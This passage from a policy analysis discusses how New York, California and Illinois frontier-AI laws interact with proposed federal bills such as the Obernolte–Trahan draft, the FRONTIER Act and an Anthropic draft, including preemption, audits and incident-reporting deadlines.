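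Suppose a developer discovers an incident on a Monday morning that both New York and California require it to report. It has until Thursday morning to tell New York, and another twelve days to send California the same facts. The second report takes an employee perhaps a few hours. The developer would have a real problem only if one state required something that the other prohibited, and disclosure laws seldom conflict like this. More often, the states will define an incident differently, and the company's lawyers will have to analyse the same event twice.

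Illinois diverged further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California dropped its own audit requirement in 2025, but a large developer that does business in both states will still need an auditor to comply with Illinois law.

R Street would not welcome this kind of convergence. When duties add up instead of conflicting, a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest version of each, so the strictest state sets the national rule. In practice, New York will determine how fast companies write incident reports and Illinois will determine whether they hire auditors, while voters in a state like Ohio have no say in either.

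An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the fear of a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality", because state laws increasingly work as national standards. OpenAI now supports the core of all three laws on similar grounds. The evidence so far favours this view, but it comes from three laws by legislators who know each other. Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate limits on the pace of AI development, with outside verification, in a joint appeal reproduced by Capitol Releases. Legislators in other states may not coordinate as well.

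More state laws are likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won six additional governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. It suggests that states might move faster than Congress. California may also diverge from its own model. In September it adopted AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors, on the same day that Newsom signed the law on outside evaluators. The register could make Illinois's audits easier to carry out, or it could impose a second set of qualifications on the same auditors.

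### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Federal inaction becomes a weaker argument for a state law as the federal government acts. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broad federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in a 269-page draft.

The draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt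 state laws for 3 years*, added that the bill would write existing federal programmes into law, making them harder for a president to cancel.

The draft's audit requirements were stricter than any state's. Illinois will require one audit a year from 2028, and California requires none. A legislator who cared mainly about independent checks on frontier developers could reasonably have accepted the deal.

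The draft would have prevented states from responding to anything new for three years. It came out about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it had been law by then, California could not have considered OpenAI's August request to extend SB 53 to models in training, because a rule on training plainly targets development. States would probably have kept their general laws on fraud and public nuisance, which do not target AI.

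Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times wrote that House Democrats rejected the plan within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the framework as a discussion draft, which its sponsors released to gather comments before introducing a bill. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. The bill's five original cosponsors included Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican.

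The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. The sponsors promised "uniform national standards" that would avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That phrase could mean federal minimums that states may exceed or limits that they may not, though only limits would guarantee uniformity.

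Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

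Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate, and thought it unclear what form a federal AI law would take. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Given how House Democrats received the June draft, they will probably insist on a narrower limit on state laws, if they accept one at all.

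### Which federal rules would close the gap?

A federal rule closes the gap that SB 53 addresses if it binds frontier developers, requires them to disclose at least as much to the public as California does, and allows penalties for false or missing reports. The main federal measures since 2025 differ widely in how far they meet these conditions.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Effect on state AI laws |
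|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Would have barred enforcement |
| Trump's order of December 2025 | Nothing | Lawsuits and pressure through broadband funding |
| Accord of September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Disclosure of catastrophic risks; audits twice a year | Would bar laws targeting model development for three years |
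| FRONTIER Act | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports | Promises uniform standards; may or may not displace state laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Assessment by registered outside evaluators | Would displace SB 53 and some other laws |

The moratorium would only have stopped states from filling the gap. It might also have been unconstitutional. In a 2018 sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate. To displace state law, Congress has to regulate private parties or give them a right. But a court could read a moratorium without federal rules as giving AI companies a right to be free of state rules, so California might well have lost a challenge. Wiener predicted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that preemption by Congress "will be litigated". He would have a much weaker case against a law like the June draft,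 which puts federal duties on the companies.

Anthropic's draft is harder to classify. The company circulated it among a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained a copy. According to Lau and colleagues, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

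The bill's power to block a model goes further than SB 53, which never lets anyone block one. But the power is very narrow, because a model that made a biological weapon much easier to build might not pose an imminent risk until somebody tried to build one. The bill's deadline is also more lenient than California's, which is 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, warned that the bill could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Critics also called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on preemption and reconsider the risk thresholds.

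The timing of federal preemption matters as much as its content. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose its system of quarterly reports, and never finished it. If Congress had displaced state laws on the day Biden signed and left the details to the department, developers would have spent those months with no state law and only an unfinished federal rule. A careful statute would displace each state duty only when the matching federal one took effect. It would also restore the state duty if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal one, which is easy to imagine after the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025.

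### SB 53 as the national standard

In February 2026, Wiener suggested the simpler solution of making SB 53 a national minimum. He said it would be a "good national standard", although he did not want it to be the only one. Route Fifty quoted him as saying that AI is "constantly evolving" and that legislators should never consider the work done. He also admitted that it was too early to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month.

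Congress could copy SB 53 quickly, because the largest companies already comply with it. A federal version would protect people in states that have no such law and let federal officials enforce its requirements themselves. It would add little to what companies publish, since a framework published for Californians is available to everyone.

SB 53 would be a bad national ceiling. The state said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside its reporting rules, and Congress would have made that omission national by adopting the law as a ceiling. ARI noted that the law also provides no emergency powers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Wiener told the conference that outside audits, which he had given up to get the bill signed, might return under California's next governor.

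By the end of 2026, Wiener wanted far more than SB 53. In November, San Francisco voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reported that he supported a strong federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, and still opposed broad preemption. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 3 December he called for "a real regulator" and for "very strong action" in the new Congress's first 100 days. He wanted to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong guardrails exist, and to cap the computing power that companies spend on research, development and training.

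A single state could not cap the computing power used in training well. If California capped training only within its borders, companies would train in Texas. If it applied the cap to every company that sells in California, it would be deciding how much computing power a Texas data centre may use, and the Commerce Clause objection would become serious. A single state can, however, require disclosure that readers everywhere can use.
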